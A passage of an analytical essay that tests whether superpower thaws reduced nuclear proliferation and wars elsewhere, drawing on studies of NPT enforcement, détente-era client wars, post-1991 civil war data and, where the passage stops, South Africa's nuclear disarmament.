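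They argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons, because an armed client would strengthen its own side. Then France got the bomb and quarrelled with Washington over NATO, and China broke with Moscow. Both superpowers learned from experience that a client with its own bomb has less need of a patron, so a superpower that helped to arm its friends could lose influence over them. This gave the two a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they remained enemies.

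But enforcement means giving up trade to impose sanctions and committing troops to back security guarantees, so the theory depends on most states preferring a world with few nuclear powers and being willing to abstain if their neighbours do. Enforcement helps to create this majority, because abstaining is much less risky for a state if the superpowers will probably stop its neighbour from acquiring nuclear weapons. More states then abstain without being coerced themselves, and the remaining pressure falls on the few that want nuclear weapons regardless of what others do.

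The arrangement could therefore also break down. If enforcement lapses, some of the willing states lose confidence and begin to hedge, so more states need coercing and enforcement becomes even harder to sustain. Petrovics describes something like the start of this, in which Russia and China now obstruct pressure on Iran and North Korea that they used to support. Julia Macdonald, reviewing Coe and Vaynman, observes that they built the model for a world of two superpowers and left open whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did.

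Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical records showing that the superpowers colluded. They chose that word because the two sides reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of other states. The superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, and withheld help and reassurance from states that wanted the bomb. Nuti rejects Coe and Vaynman's account of how the collusion began but agrees that they document it abundantly.

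Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the NPT or broke its rules, and report that the data support the theory's predictions. They conclude that the regime (the treaty together with the controls and pressures around it) has reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had not found.

Data on reactions are good evidence that the superpowers enforced the rule, but weaker evidence of how many bombs this prevented, because enforcers choose their targets. Kaplow (2015) finds that the arms control agreements a state has already joined affect how likely other governments are to take costly action against it. He argues that enforcers look for signs of whether pressure will change a state's behaviour. If so, enforcers chose some of the states that gave way because they were likely to do so, and those states might have stopped under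 less pressure.

### Many small arms races

Verdier explains what the superpowers had to offer, and to whom. He treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many separate contests between pairs of local rivals.

In each pair, let *z* stand for the intensity of the rivalry and *c* for the cost of building a bomb. If neither state builds one, both score 0. If both do, neither gains an advantage and each scores −*c*. If only one does, it scores *z* − *c* and the other scores −*z*. When *z* is larger than *c*, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither armed than if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two states may be unable to escape it without outside help.

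Verdier models the superpowers and their partners as a single player who offers each state a benefit *a* for joining the treaty and threatens a penalty *d* for staying out. A state joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The bribe and the threat together must at least match what the state would gain by arming. With a rivalry of 5 and a building cost of 2, they must be worth at least 3. A threat can replace a bribe, but making it credible also takes resources.

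A state might also join and cheat. Suppose a cheat escapes detection with probability *q* and keeps the benefit, but otherwise loses it and suffers a further penalty *s*. This set-up implies that a state will comply only if

(1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the benefit and the penalty must together be worth twice the gain from arming. Deterrence therefore requires both inspection and punishment, but different parties supply them. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections, while punishment depends on states. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the agency nor the NPT is designed to enforce anything or has the power to do so.

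Some invented numbers show why the superpowers used several instruments. Suppose 100 states would gain 1 unit from arming, 20 would gain 3, and 4 would gain 10. Ignoring penalties, a single offer generous enough for everyone would cost 124 × 10 = 1,240. An offer of 1 to everybody willing to take it, with a private supplement of 2 for each of the 20 harder cases, would cost only 160. Winning over the last four would take another 40. If the superpowers value each one's restraint at less than 10, they will leave those states outside, and may punish them. (Private deals also take time and effort to negotiate, which is why a common treaty is better for the easy cases.)

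Verdier finds all three groups in the history. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and others had no serious nuclear rivalry, and ratified quickly because membership gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase, and Taiwan had a similar experience in 1975–76. No available mixture of offers and threats could have persuaded Israel, India or Pakistan to join.

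The events don't fit the groups neatly. Verdier writes that NATO members, already under American protection, were with few exceptions ready to sign and ratify the treaty when they got the chance. West Germany, the ally that mattered most, waited more than a year to sign and almost seven years to ratify. The American guarantee evidently didn't remove all of West Germany's objections.

The model's relevance to the cascade claim is that the superpowers' own arsenals don't appear in either inequality. A state considers whether its neighbour has the bomb, what the superpowers will pay, and how they will punish it. If Washington and Moscow each scrapped half their warheads, that would change the calculation only if the cuts altered a guarantee or a threat. Verdier knows that the superpowers never delivered the promised disarmament, and that this has caused trouble at every conference to review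 the treaty. Because he leaves this out of the model, it can't show that the superpowers' example had no effect, but it does offer an explanation of the treaty's wide membership that doesn't depend on their example.

Verdier also gives an example of a thaw making proliferation worse. In his account, Soviet promises of protection became less credible in the late 1980s, Russia formally withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea, Iraq and Iran then accelerated their nuclear programmes. This is plausible for North Korea, which depended on Moscow. It is less plausible for Iraq and Iran, because they had just fought each other for eight years, which gave both a strong reason to accelerate anyway, and because Iran wasn't a Soviet client.

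### What the historians dispute

In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Nuti traces superpower cooperation to strategic parity, in which each side could devastate the other. He doubts that French behaviour in NATO or Chinese quarrels with Moscow changed the superpowers' minds. While the United States was largely safe from Soviet attack, it could share nuclear weapons with European allies at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, every additional country able to fire nuclear weapons put the United States itself at risk. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger clear to both governments. Both then wanted to stabilise Europe, and keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany was central to that. Nuti sees non-proliferation as partly a result of the superpowers' rapprochement, not its cause.

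He has striking evidence for the German part. In a document that the historian Balazs Szalontai found, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations stated plainly that the treaty was directed against West Germany. An Indian or Pakistani bomb, the diplomat thought, would cause no serious international tension, whereas a West German one would bring the danger of a third world war. Moscow did object in 1967–68 when India criticised the treaty, but apparently because it feared that Bonn would copy the criticism. When India carried out a nuclear test in May 1974, the Soviet government refrained from condemning it. West Germany had by then signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. (Nuti writes that Bonn had ratified as well, though it did so formally only in 1975.)

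Another explanation is that China's nuclear test in October 1964 changed American policy. Miller (2015) argues this in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, a draft based largely on American archives. Miller reasons that a friend's bomb isn't obviously bad for the United States, since it deters a common enemy and frees American forces for use elsewhere, and that stopping a friend has serious drawbacks. A rule against everyone, friends included, therefore makes sense only if one state's bomb is likely to lead others to get their own, until an enemy has one. China was poor and was the first nuclear power in its region, so its success suggested that many others could do the same. Miller shows that Washington was fairly relaxed about sharing nuclear weapons before 1964. Eisenhower thought that European allies should have their own, and Kennedy would not give up the Multilateral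 Force to get a treaty.

Miller also describes the work of Dane Swango, who argues that the real targets of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were West Germany and India. Because the treaty placed the same obligations on every non-nuclear state, the superpowers could constrain those two without singling them out.

These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Parity explains why the superpowers wanted to calm Europe in the early 1960s, but an agreement about Germany alone could have done that. Parity doesn't by itself explain why they wanted a rule that also covered Mexico and Morocco. Fear of dominoes and Swango's point about politeness both explain the rule's breadth. Coe and Vaynman can also reply that their theory is mostly about how the regime holds together, and that the superpowers could collude even if they first wanted the regime for different reasons.

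The disagreement matters because the cascade claim requires that the superpowers first tried to make their own rivalry safer and that this effort then restrained others, which is what happened if Nuti is right. If Miller is right, a dangerous development in a third state pushed the superpowers to cooperate, so the influence ran the other way. Both probably happened. Miller's account fits the timing of the American change better, but it covers only the United States, and Nuti's evidence is stronger for the Soviet side.

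Coe and Vaynman's account explains uneven enforcement less well. Nuti objects that they divide the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, neglecting the many in between, and can't easily explain why a superpower pressed a country hard in one year and ignored it in another. The United States tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, then settled for asking them not to test or declare them. It needed Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said his government still objected to the Pakistani programme but would set the matter aside for the time being.

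A defender of the theory could say that the regime can survive a few exceptions, as long as most governments still expect their neighbours to abstain. That seems right for the world as a whole, but it offers little reassurance about South Asia, where the exceptions were each other's neighbours. The superpowers' willingness to enforce the regime also depended on the state of their rivalry. Nuti calls non-proliferation a "luxury" for both of them. When the Cold War grew tense, they needed their clients more and policed them less, so in this respect a calmer rivalry did reduce risk elsewhere.

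### Example or pressure?

The argument that the superpowers led by example is weakest on warhead numbers. The American stockpile peaked at just over 31,000 warheads in 1967, during the NPT negotiations, and the Soviet stockpile grew until the mid-1980s, when it held roughly 40,000. Non-nuclear states could hardly have been copying reductions that hadn't happened, yet most of the world signed the treaty. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* notes that the treaty's framers themselves described the superpowers' continued build-up as the greatest proliferation threat.

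Large arsenals even helped limit proliferation. Gavin points out that the United States discouraged allies from building bombs by extending its nuclear umbrella over them, which required more American nuclear forces, not fewer. Knopf finds that allies pay more attention to the quality of the relationship than to warhead numbers, which suggests that the need for large arsenals can be overstated. Still, the policy that kept West Germany and Japan non-nuclear did not involve superpower disarmament.

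The bargain was also less generous than its supporters claim. According to Gavin and colleagues, Swango found that the American promise of civilian nuclear help mostly continued existing policy. At the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of disarmament. That September the Chinese vice-premier Ji Dengkui, citing Henry Kissinger, told a Romanian colleague that treaties were pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time. China had its own reasons to disparage a superpower treaty, but the Romanian, whose country had joined the treaty, agreed.

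It is easy to find evidence that the superpowers put pressure on other states. The NPT originally let states outside it buy nuclear material under looser safeguards than members had to accept. Verdier describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, which together controlled almost all nuclear fuel supplies until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding full safeguards from every buyer. In the mid-1970s they joined other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Kissinger brought in France even though it was still outside the NPT. None of these steps required the superpowers to give up any warheads.

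The superpowers did accept one real restraint on themselves. Both promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to other states or help them build their own, and Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. This probably reassured other states more than a cut in warheads would have. Tage Erlander, the prime minister of Sweden, told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build a bomb quickly and easily but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. He hoped the great powers would agree to end tests and stop new countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, so that his government would never have to decide. Sweden ended its programme in 1972.

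Sweden is therefore a fair example of following, though Erlander wanted the superpowers to control their allies, above all West Germany, rather than to set a moral example. A deal between Washington and Moscow was the surest way to get that control.

### The four questions

The change among the core states clearly came first for the test ban, but the order is mixed for the NPT. The thaw after the Cuban missile crisis came before the superpowers' draft, but Ireland had asked for a treaty years earlier, and China's bomb gave Washington a new reason to want one. Other states had to wait more for the superpowers to be willing to enforce the idea than for the idea itself.

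Some decision makers elsewhere did respond to the superpower thaw. Erlander's statement is the best evidence, because he named in advance the agreement that would let Sweden abstain from building nuclear weapons. South Korea responded to a threat to its reactor, which is evidence of enforcement rather than of following the superpowers' example. India, Pakistan and Israel accepted the test ban but rejected the NPT. The treaties' terms can explain the difference, since a state could obey the test ban and still build a bomb, while the NPT would have required it to give up that option. Goodwill between the superpowers can't explain it, because the same thaw lay behind both treaties.

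Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no rival worth arming against, or no means of building a bomb, and would have stayed non-nuclear without it. Alliances that existed because of the Cold War restrained others. The Cuban crisis may also have frightened governments away from nuclear weapons, independently of the treaty. These causes don't account very well for states such as Sweden and South Korea, which had both the means and a reason to build a bomb.

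France and China did not sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, whereas India and Pakistan, which had both signed, tested only underground. This rough comparison suggests that the ban affected how its members behaved, although states that intend to obey a rule are also more likely to sign it.

The NPT is harder to judge because the superpowers offered it to everybody. Five states tested a first bomb between 1945 and 1964, and only five more have acquired one in the sixty-odd years since. That fits Coe and Vaynman's claim that the regime worked, though Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty opened, and alliances could explain much of the slowdown. Argentina and Brazil are evidence against that claim, since they stayed outside the NPT for decades and built no bombs. Tatiana Coutto, whose work Gavin and colleagues review, credits this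 to trust that the two countries developed through their own arrangements on atomic energy. They had the sort of local rivalry that Verdier describes, and on Coutto's account they settled it largely by themselves.

Lower risk between the superpowers also reduced risk elsewhere in the 1960s, mainly through joint enforcement and a promise not to give nuclear weapons to allies. The effect was strongest where a state wanted its rivals restrained more than it wanted a bomb. The superpowers also enforced the rules selectively, and their later record gives little reason to think that better relations would have made either of them confront a client it still needed.

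## Two superpower thaws and the wars elsewhere

After the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union eased their rivalry twice. Détente began with arms agreements in 1972 and ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A second thaw began in 1987, when the two governments agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991. During détente both superpowers kept arming clients in other countries, and the clients' wars helped end détente. During the second thaw they cut off many clients, after which some wars ended and others got worse.

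### A promise to leave other countries alone

At their Moscow summit in May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. On 29 May they added a declaration of principles, reproduced in full in the American Presidency Project's *Basic Principles of Relations*. The declaration came close to turning the cascade claim into a promise. The superpowers accepted that they, like the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, had a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would raise international tension. They said they would promote conditions in which no country suffered outside interference. They also agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense, directly or indirectly, was inconsistent with peaceful relations.

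The declaration didn't define such an advantage or provide any way to complain about one. Its last article preserved each side's existing obligations to other countries, so both could keep arming their allies. American Foreign Relations' *The high point of superpower diplomacy* reports that Moscow drafted the text and Washington accepted it without significant changes, and argues that the declaration obscured the interests at the heart of the rivalry.

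The two sides also read the clause on unilateral advantage differently. A Soviet commentary from February 1973, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, welcomed it as a break with the American belief in military superiority. Soviet officials did not think the clause stopped them from helping national liberation movements, but many Americans thought it did.

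In June 1973 the superpowers signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war that built on the Basic Principles (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). They also set out principles for a permanent treaty on strategic weapons, which they hoped to sign in 1974. These principles, published in the United Nations treaty series, repeat the clause on unilateral advantage. From then on, each side could treat the other's conduct in Africa or the Middle East as a breach of the understanding on which arms control was based.

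### October 1973

President Anwar Sadat of Egypt feared that the superpowers had agreed in Moscow to leave the Middle East as it was, with Israel still holding the Sinai peninsula. In July 1972 he sent most of his Soviet military advisers home, and he began to plan a war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet government had started flying Soviet families out of both countries two days earlier but did not warn Washington. American and Israeli intelligence had assured Henry Kissinger, the new secretary of state, that no attack was coming, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*.

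Both superpowers flew weapons to their clients. On 22 October 1973 they jointly arranged a ceasefire through the Security Council, but documents in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) show that Kissinger secretly let Israel breach it. Israeli forces then trapped Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October, in his *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that all supporters of détente would welcome this, but that Moscow would have to consider acting alone if Washington refused.

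That night, while Nixon slept, Kissinger and other officials put American forces around the world on DEFCON III. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* describes this as the highest state of peacetime readiness. Nixon later called Brezhnev's letter perhaps the most serious threat to US-Soviet relations since the Cuban missile crisis. The danger passed within days. Soviet troops never came, and the United Nations sent a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet soldiers.

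Historians disagree about what Moscow wanted. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises a reading of newer documents according to which the Soviet Union was managing the crisis badly, not trying to undermine American influence. Kissinger thought the Soviets were exploiting the Watergate scandal, and told Nixon's chief of staff that they would not have challenged "a functioning President". Washington also passed up a chance to enforce a settlement jointly. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon had instructed Kissinger a few days earlier to seek one that the two superpowers would impose together, and Kissinger refused.

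Détente therefore did not stop the war, and Sadat started it partly because he feared being frozen out. Better relations may still have helped to contain it. Brezhnev used the hotline to protest about the trapped army, and the superpowers negotiated a ceasefire. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a superpower war partly to direct communication and to decision times measured in hours, and both were present that week. But the hotline dated from 1963, so détente can't be the whole explanation.

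### Angola, the Ogaden and the arms treaty

In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and the new government soon gave up its African colonies. Three armed movements fought over Angola, which was due to become independent in November 1975. The Soviet Union armed one of them, the MPLA, and the United States sent covert aid to the other two, the FNLA and UNITA. South African troops invaded in October to help the FNLA and UNITA, and Cuba sent soldiers to save the MPLA, about 36,000 by early 1976. The MPLA won control of the capital, and the US Congress cut off covert funds, but the civil war went on for most of the next 27 years.

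The fighting quickly affected relations between the superpowers. In 1974 Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, had agreed with Brezhnev on ceilings for a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II. When Ronald Reagan attacked him from the right in the 1976 Republican primaries, Ford stopped using the word "détente" and put off the treaty. Angola was only one of the complaints against him, but opponents of arms control could cite it as a vivid example of Soviet bad faith.

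In July 1977 Somalia, a Soviet client, invaded the Ogaden, a mostly ethnic Somali region of Ethiopia. Moscow had tried to prevent the war and had been courting Ethiopia's new Marxist government. It now backed Ethiopia, and Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers. A Soviet airlift of weapons and roughly 15,000 Cuban troops helped Ethiopia drive the Somali army out by March 1978. Somalia turned to the United States for support.

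Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, exaggerated when he later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, more than a year after the Somali retreat. But the treaty still needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, and each Soviet success in Africa made those votes harder to win. Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect its limits anyway, so the wars damaged arms control without removing every restraint on the arsenals.

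This is the upward effect from the worked example, and it is easier to document in the 1970s than any downward effect.

Détente clearly failed to restrain those wars, but it is much less clear whether it made them more likely, and there is little evidence that it caused them. The superpowers had fought through clients in the Congo and Vietnam before 1972, and Portugal's revolution would have opened up Angola in any case, although the pattern looks like a shift from nuclear competition to competition through clients. Clients also made some of the decisions. Fidel Castro appears to have sent his first combat troops to Angola on his own initiative, and Somalia attacked against Soviet advice.

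### When the patrons stopped paying

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted better relations with the West and saw many of the country's clients as a burden. During this later thaw, arms and money did stop flowing to several wars.

| War | Who stopped supplying whom, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador | Moscow told Washington that it had sent no arms since the end of 1988 to Nicaragua, which was helping the rebels. In 1990 the US Congress withheld half of the government's military aid for the following year. | Peace agreement in January 1992. The rebels became a political party. |
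| Mozambique | South Africa reduced its help to the Renamo rebels, and Moscow its help to the government, in the late 1980s. | Peace agreement in October 1992, elections in 1994. |
| Cambodia | Vietnam withdrew its troops in September 1989. Soviet aid to Vietnam and the Cambodian government fell sharply in 1990–91. China stopped arming the Khmer Rouge at about the time of the peace agreement. | Peace agreement in October 1991. The Khmer Rouge fought on until the late 1990s. |
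| Afghanistan | Soviet troops left in February 1989. Moscow and Washington agreed to stop arming the two sides from 1 January 1992. | The government fell in April 1992. The victors fought each other. |

El Salvador fits the patron route best, since both sides lost outside support, which gave each a reason to settle. But the rebels' offensive of November 1989 had also shown that neither side could win, and Congress withheld aid mainly because Salvadoran soldiers had murdered six Jesuit priests. The superpower thaw made it easier for Congress to act, because the rebels seemed less of a threat once Moscow was retreating.

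Mozambique is a weaker case. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells 2010) lists four insurgencies that ended as a direct result of the end of the Cold War, in Mozambique, El Salvador, Guatemala and Nicaragua. Yet in Mozambique the superpowers were not backing opposite sides, and they were not the only patrons that mattered. White-ruled Rhodesia and then South Africa had backed Renamo, while Washington was giving economic aid to the government. South Africa had its own reasons to withdraw, and a severe drought in 1991–92 left both armies short of food.

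The important rivalries in Cambodia were between China and the Soviet Union and between China and Vietnam. Both eased at about the same time as the rivalry between the superpowers. Kalyvas and Balcells classify the Khmer Rouge as a group that relied mainly on domestic resources, which is odd, since China had armed it for more than a decade. It might be better to say that the group found another income by selling gems and timber through Thailand. That income let it reject the settlement China had accepted.

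Afghanistan provides the clearest evidence of how much supplies mattered. President Najibullah's government survived for three years after Soviet troops left, while Soviet fuel, food and weapons kept arriving. It fell less than four months after the supplies stopped, when a militia commander it could no longer pay changed sides. The superpowers had explicitly negotiated the cut-off and applied it to both sides, but it did not bring peace. The government needed Soviet supplies to survive, while its enemies had large stocks and other patrons in Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The victors then fought each other, destroying much of Kabul, and the Taliban took the city in 1996.

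Somalia had had two patrons by then. Kalyvas and Balcells cite a figure of about 3,600 Soviet advisers working there in 1974, and the United States took over as the main supplier after the Ogaden war. Washington suspended military aid in the late 1980s, when the government was bombing its own cities and Somalia had lost most of its value as a base against the Soviet Union. The government fell in January 1991, and militias divided the country. Kalyvas and Balcells blame the national army's collapse on the end of American money. The army was already losing a civil war, so the loss of aid probably hastened its collapse but was not the only cause.

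Yugoslavia was a client of neither superpower, and both had wanted it to stay neutral and united. Western governments had lent to it generously, and fear of a Soviet invasion had helped hold it together. When Warren Zimmermann arrived as American ambassador in 1989, he told Yugoslav leaders that their country no longer had its old strategic importance. War began in 1991. Debt, nationalism and ambitious politicians would have threatened the federation anyway, but the thaw removed one reason for it to stay together and made outsiders less willing to try to preserve it.

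### How civil wars changed after 1991

These cases are memorable, which makes them a poor sample. Kalyvas and Balcells studied 147 civil wars that began between 1944 and 2004. Each killed more than 1,000 people, and in each the government of a recognised state was one of the main combatants. They classified the wars by the weapons each side used in the first year. In a conventional war both sides have artillery and armour. In an irregular war only the government has them, so the rebels fight as guerrillas. In a "symmetric nonconventional" war neither side has them, and the fighting is mostly between militias. The yearly rates in the table are their totals divided by the number of years in each period.

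| Type of war | Began 1944–90 | Share | New wars a year | Began 1991–2004 | Share | New wars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 28 | 27.7% | 0.6 | 22 | 47.8% | 1.6 |
| Irregular | 67 | 66.3% | 1.4 | 12 | 26.1% | 0.9 |
| Symmetric nonconventional | 6 | 5.9% | 0.1 | 12 | 26.1% | 0.9 |
| All | 101 | 100% | 2.1 | 46 | 100% | 3.3 |

Guerrilla war fell from two-thirds of new wars to about a quarter. The result barely changes when Kalyvas and Balcells control for mountainous terrain, national income and whether the war was ethnic.

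They explain it by what the superpowers had supplied. Aid strengthened both governments and rebels, but it helped rebels more, because training, revolutionary beliefs and a tested military doctrine allowed groups that had been too weak to fight to sustain an insurgency. When this support ended, some governments faced no serious rebels and had peace. Others, above all in sub-Saharan Africa, had depended so heavily on aid that even badly armed militias could challenge them. Where communist federations broke up, the new states and their opponents inherited parts of the old armies, and 10 of the 12 civil wars in these states were conventional.

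The break-up of these federations doesn't account for the whole shift. Without those 12 wars, only 10 of the remaining 34 that began after 1990 were irregular (29%).

On these figures, new guerrilla wars became about 40% less frequent, but new civil wars overall became more frequent. Kalyvas and Balcells expect the newer types to be shorter but more intense. Their findings are good evidence that the end of the Cold War affected distant civil wars, but much weaker evidence that it made the world safer.

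Their numbers also depend on which conflicts count as civil wars. They adapted a list by the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, who has since found with Schulhofer-Wohl, in *Sovereignty Rupture as a Central Concept in Quantitative Measures of Civil War*, that small changes in how researchers code wars can change the conclusions, a problem for the whole field. Using another list, Fearon (2017), in *Civil War & the Current International System*, finds that civil wars have begun at about 2.2 a year since 1945, with at most a slight downward trend. The jump from 2.1 to 3.3 may therefore partly reflect the choice of list, and a second period that is short and starts with the bad years of the early 1990s.

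Other critics object to the way Kalyvas describes the Cold War. The Broker's *Reaction to Stathis Kalyvas*, which answers another of his essays, rejects the idea that the period was a "long peace" because the superpowers fought proxy wars outside Europe.

### Counting the wars

In Fearon's list, the number of wars under way rose steadily throughout the Cold War, peaked at 48 in 1992, then fell to around 30 and stayed there for about fifteen years. The long rise occurred because fewer wars ended than began, not because outbreaks became more frequent. On average, 2.2 wars began and 1.77 ended each year, a difference of 0.43 that adds up to about 30 unfinished wars over seventy years.

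The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden uses a lower threshold, 25 battle deaths in a year, and includes wars between states. Its series rose from roughly 40 conflicts in the late 1980s to about 50 in the early 1990s, then fell to a little over 30 at its lowest in the 2000s. It has since climbed to record levels. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025), in *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*, report 61 conflicts in 2024, up from 59 the year before. The newest figure, in Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), is 65 for 2025. Thirteen of those were wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992, and eight were conflicts between states, up from two in 2023. (Uppsala revises its counts. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts 65 at six above any earlier year, which implies that the total for 2024 is no longer 61.)

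These totals are a poor test of the cascade claim. The count peaked in 1991–92, when relations between Washington and Moscow were at their best since the Second World War. It was low in the 2000s and is at a record now, when relations among the core states are bad. That pattern fits the claim only if a thaw takes several years to have an effect, or if the wars of the Soviet and Yugoslav break-ups hid an early improvement. Much of the recent killing is also not spillover, because Russia, a core state, is doing the fighting itself. Its war in Ukraine accounted for about 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025.

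Researchers also disagree about what caused the fall after 1992. The *Human Security Report 2005* calls the end of the Cold War the most important reason. Fearon gives part of the credit to UN peacekeeping, which requires the permanent members of the Security Council to cooperate. The UN had fewer than four missions in the field in an average year before 1989, and has had about 17 since 1993. Of the 51 civil wars on his list that ended between 1991 and 2014, 21 had a peacekeeping mission. Peace lasts longer where missions go, even though they tend to go to the harder cases, so Fearon thinks it plausible that they explain a meaningful part of the decline.

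His averages also imply that about 2.1 wars ended each year after 1990, up from about 1.6 before. But many more wars were under way by then, so more would probably have ended even without help from the great powers.

### A thaw or a collapse?

The largest problem with the evidence from 1987–91 is that one of the two rivals, the Soviet Union, was collapsing. It may have abandoned its clients because it had made peace with Washington, or because it could no longer afford to support them. The difference matters for an agreement among today's great powers, none of which is about to collapse.

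Some Soviet withdrawals came too early for bankruptcy to be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union could still afford to prolong the wars in Afghanistan and Angola when Gorbachev announced the retreat from Afghanistan in February 1988 and when the superpowers helped negotiate a settlement for Angola and Namibia that December. Moscow kept supplying the Afghan president, Najibullah, and agreed to stop only in September 1991, weeks after a failed coup had left the Soviet state close to collapse.

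American restraint was patchier. Washington kept arming UNITA into 1991 and the Afghan rebels until the end of that year. Congress had ended military aid to Nicaragua's rebels in 1988, largely because of the Iran–Contra scandal. If the thaw had worked mainly through mutual restraint, the two sides' withdrawals should have matched more closely.

Kalyvas and Balcells report in a footnote that they tried every dividing year from 1985 to 2000. The break in conventional and guerrilla wars was sharpest at 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved, while the break in militia wars was sharpest at 1989. This suggests that the Soviet collapse, rather than the agreements of 1987 and 1988, explains the change, but the evidence is weak because rebels and governments can fight on for years with the weapons they already have. Their follow-up, *Does Warfare Matter* (2017), also links the change to the move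 from two superpowers to one.

The Soviet collapse explains peacekeeping less well than any other part of the record. The number of missions stayed high for more than twenty years afterward, and every mission needed the consent of Russia and China. But Russia was weak and dependent on Western money for the first decade, so its consent in those years may not predict what a stronger rival would accept.

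The 1972 understandings are therefore a better guide to how two strong rivals will behave. Both superpowers could afford to support client states at the time, and although both signed a promise of restraint, neither gave up a client it valued.

### The four questions

In the 1970s the change among the core states came first, since the superpowers signed the Basic Principles before all three wars. The evidence for the later thaw is mixed. The presidents of five Central American countries agreed on a regional peace plan in August 1987, four months before the superpowers signed their missile treaty, and South Africa had first promised to stop helping Renamo in 1984.

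Decision makers elsewhere did respond to the thaws. Sadat prepared for war. In Afghanistan, commanders deserted a government that had lost its supplies. The Mozambican government officially gave up Marxism–Leninism in 1989, as Soviet support declined. They were all reacting to what a patron would or wouldn't provide, rather than following the superpowers' example.

Causes other than the thaws help explain some of these outcomes. Stalemate and the murder of the priests explain much of why the war in El Salvador ended, as do drought and South African politics in Mozambique. The Soviet collapse could instead explain nearly every aid cut-off after 1990. For the 1970s, decolonisation and local ambition explain why the wars started, but not why the superpowers joined them after promising restraint.

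Kalyvas and Balcells list ten guerrilla wars that were under way when the Cold War ended. Four ended as a result. Three others, in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia, continued in another form. The last three, in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, went on as guerrilla wars, which Kalyvas and Balcells attribute to the rebels' independence from foreign money. So four of the seven wars that depended on outside support ended, while all three of the others continued. If Cambodia is counted as dependent because of China's aid, four of eight dependent wars ended and both of the others continued. This fits the idea that the thaw ended wars by reducing patrons' support, but the sample is tiny and the list seems incomplete. For example, it omits the communist insurgency in the Philippines, which was then more than twenty years old.

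According to Lacina's review of *Wars Without End* (2025), a book by the political scientist Noel Anderson, rival foreign states armed or otherwise helped opposite sides in about 40% of civil wars during the Cold War, but in only 20% after 1990. Wars with rival backers lasted longer in both periods. Lacina points out that intractable wars may attract rival patrons, and that wars without any foreign help appear to end soonest, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's idea that one unopposed patron could bring a quick victory. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides in just 11% of Cold War civil wars. In the other 89%, an agreement between them to stop supplying their clients would have left at least one side's support unchanged.

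## South Africa's dismantled bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union armed opposite sides in a minority of civil wars, including Angola's. South Africa also fought in Angola, and it secretly built a few nuclear weapons, partly because Soviet-backed Cuban troops had arrived in the region. In December 1988, with help from both superpowers, Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops. By mid-1991 South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No other country has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all, so this is the clearest candidate for a case in which reduced tension between the superpowers led another country to disarm.

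In the security explanation, better relations with the United States led the Soviet Union to want Cuba out of Angola, and the Cuban withdrawal made South Africa safe enough that it no longer needed its bombs. There is evidence for each step, but the last is much less certain.

### A bomb to bring the Americans

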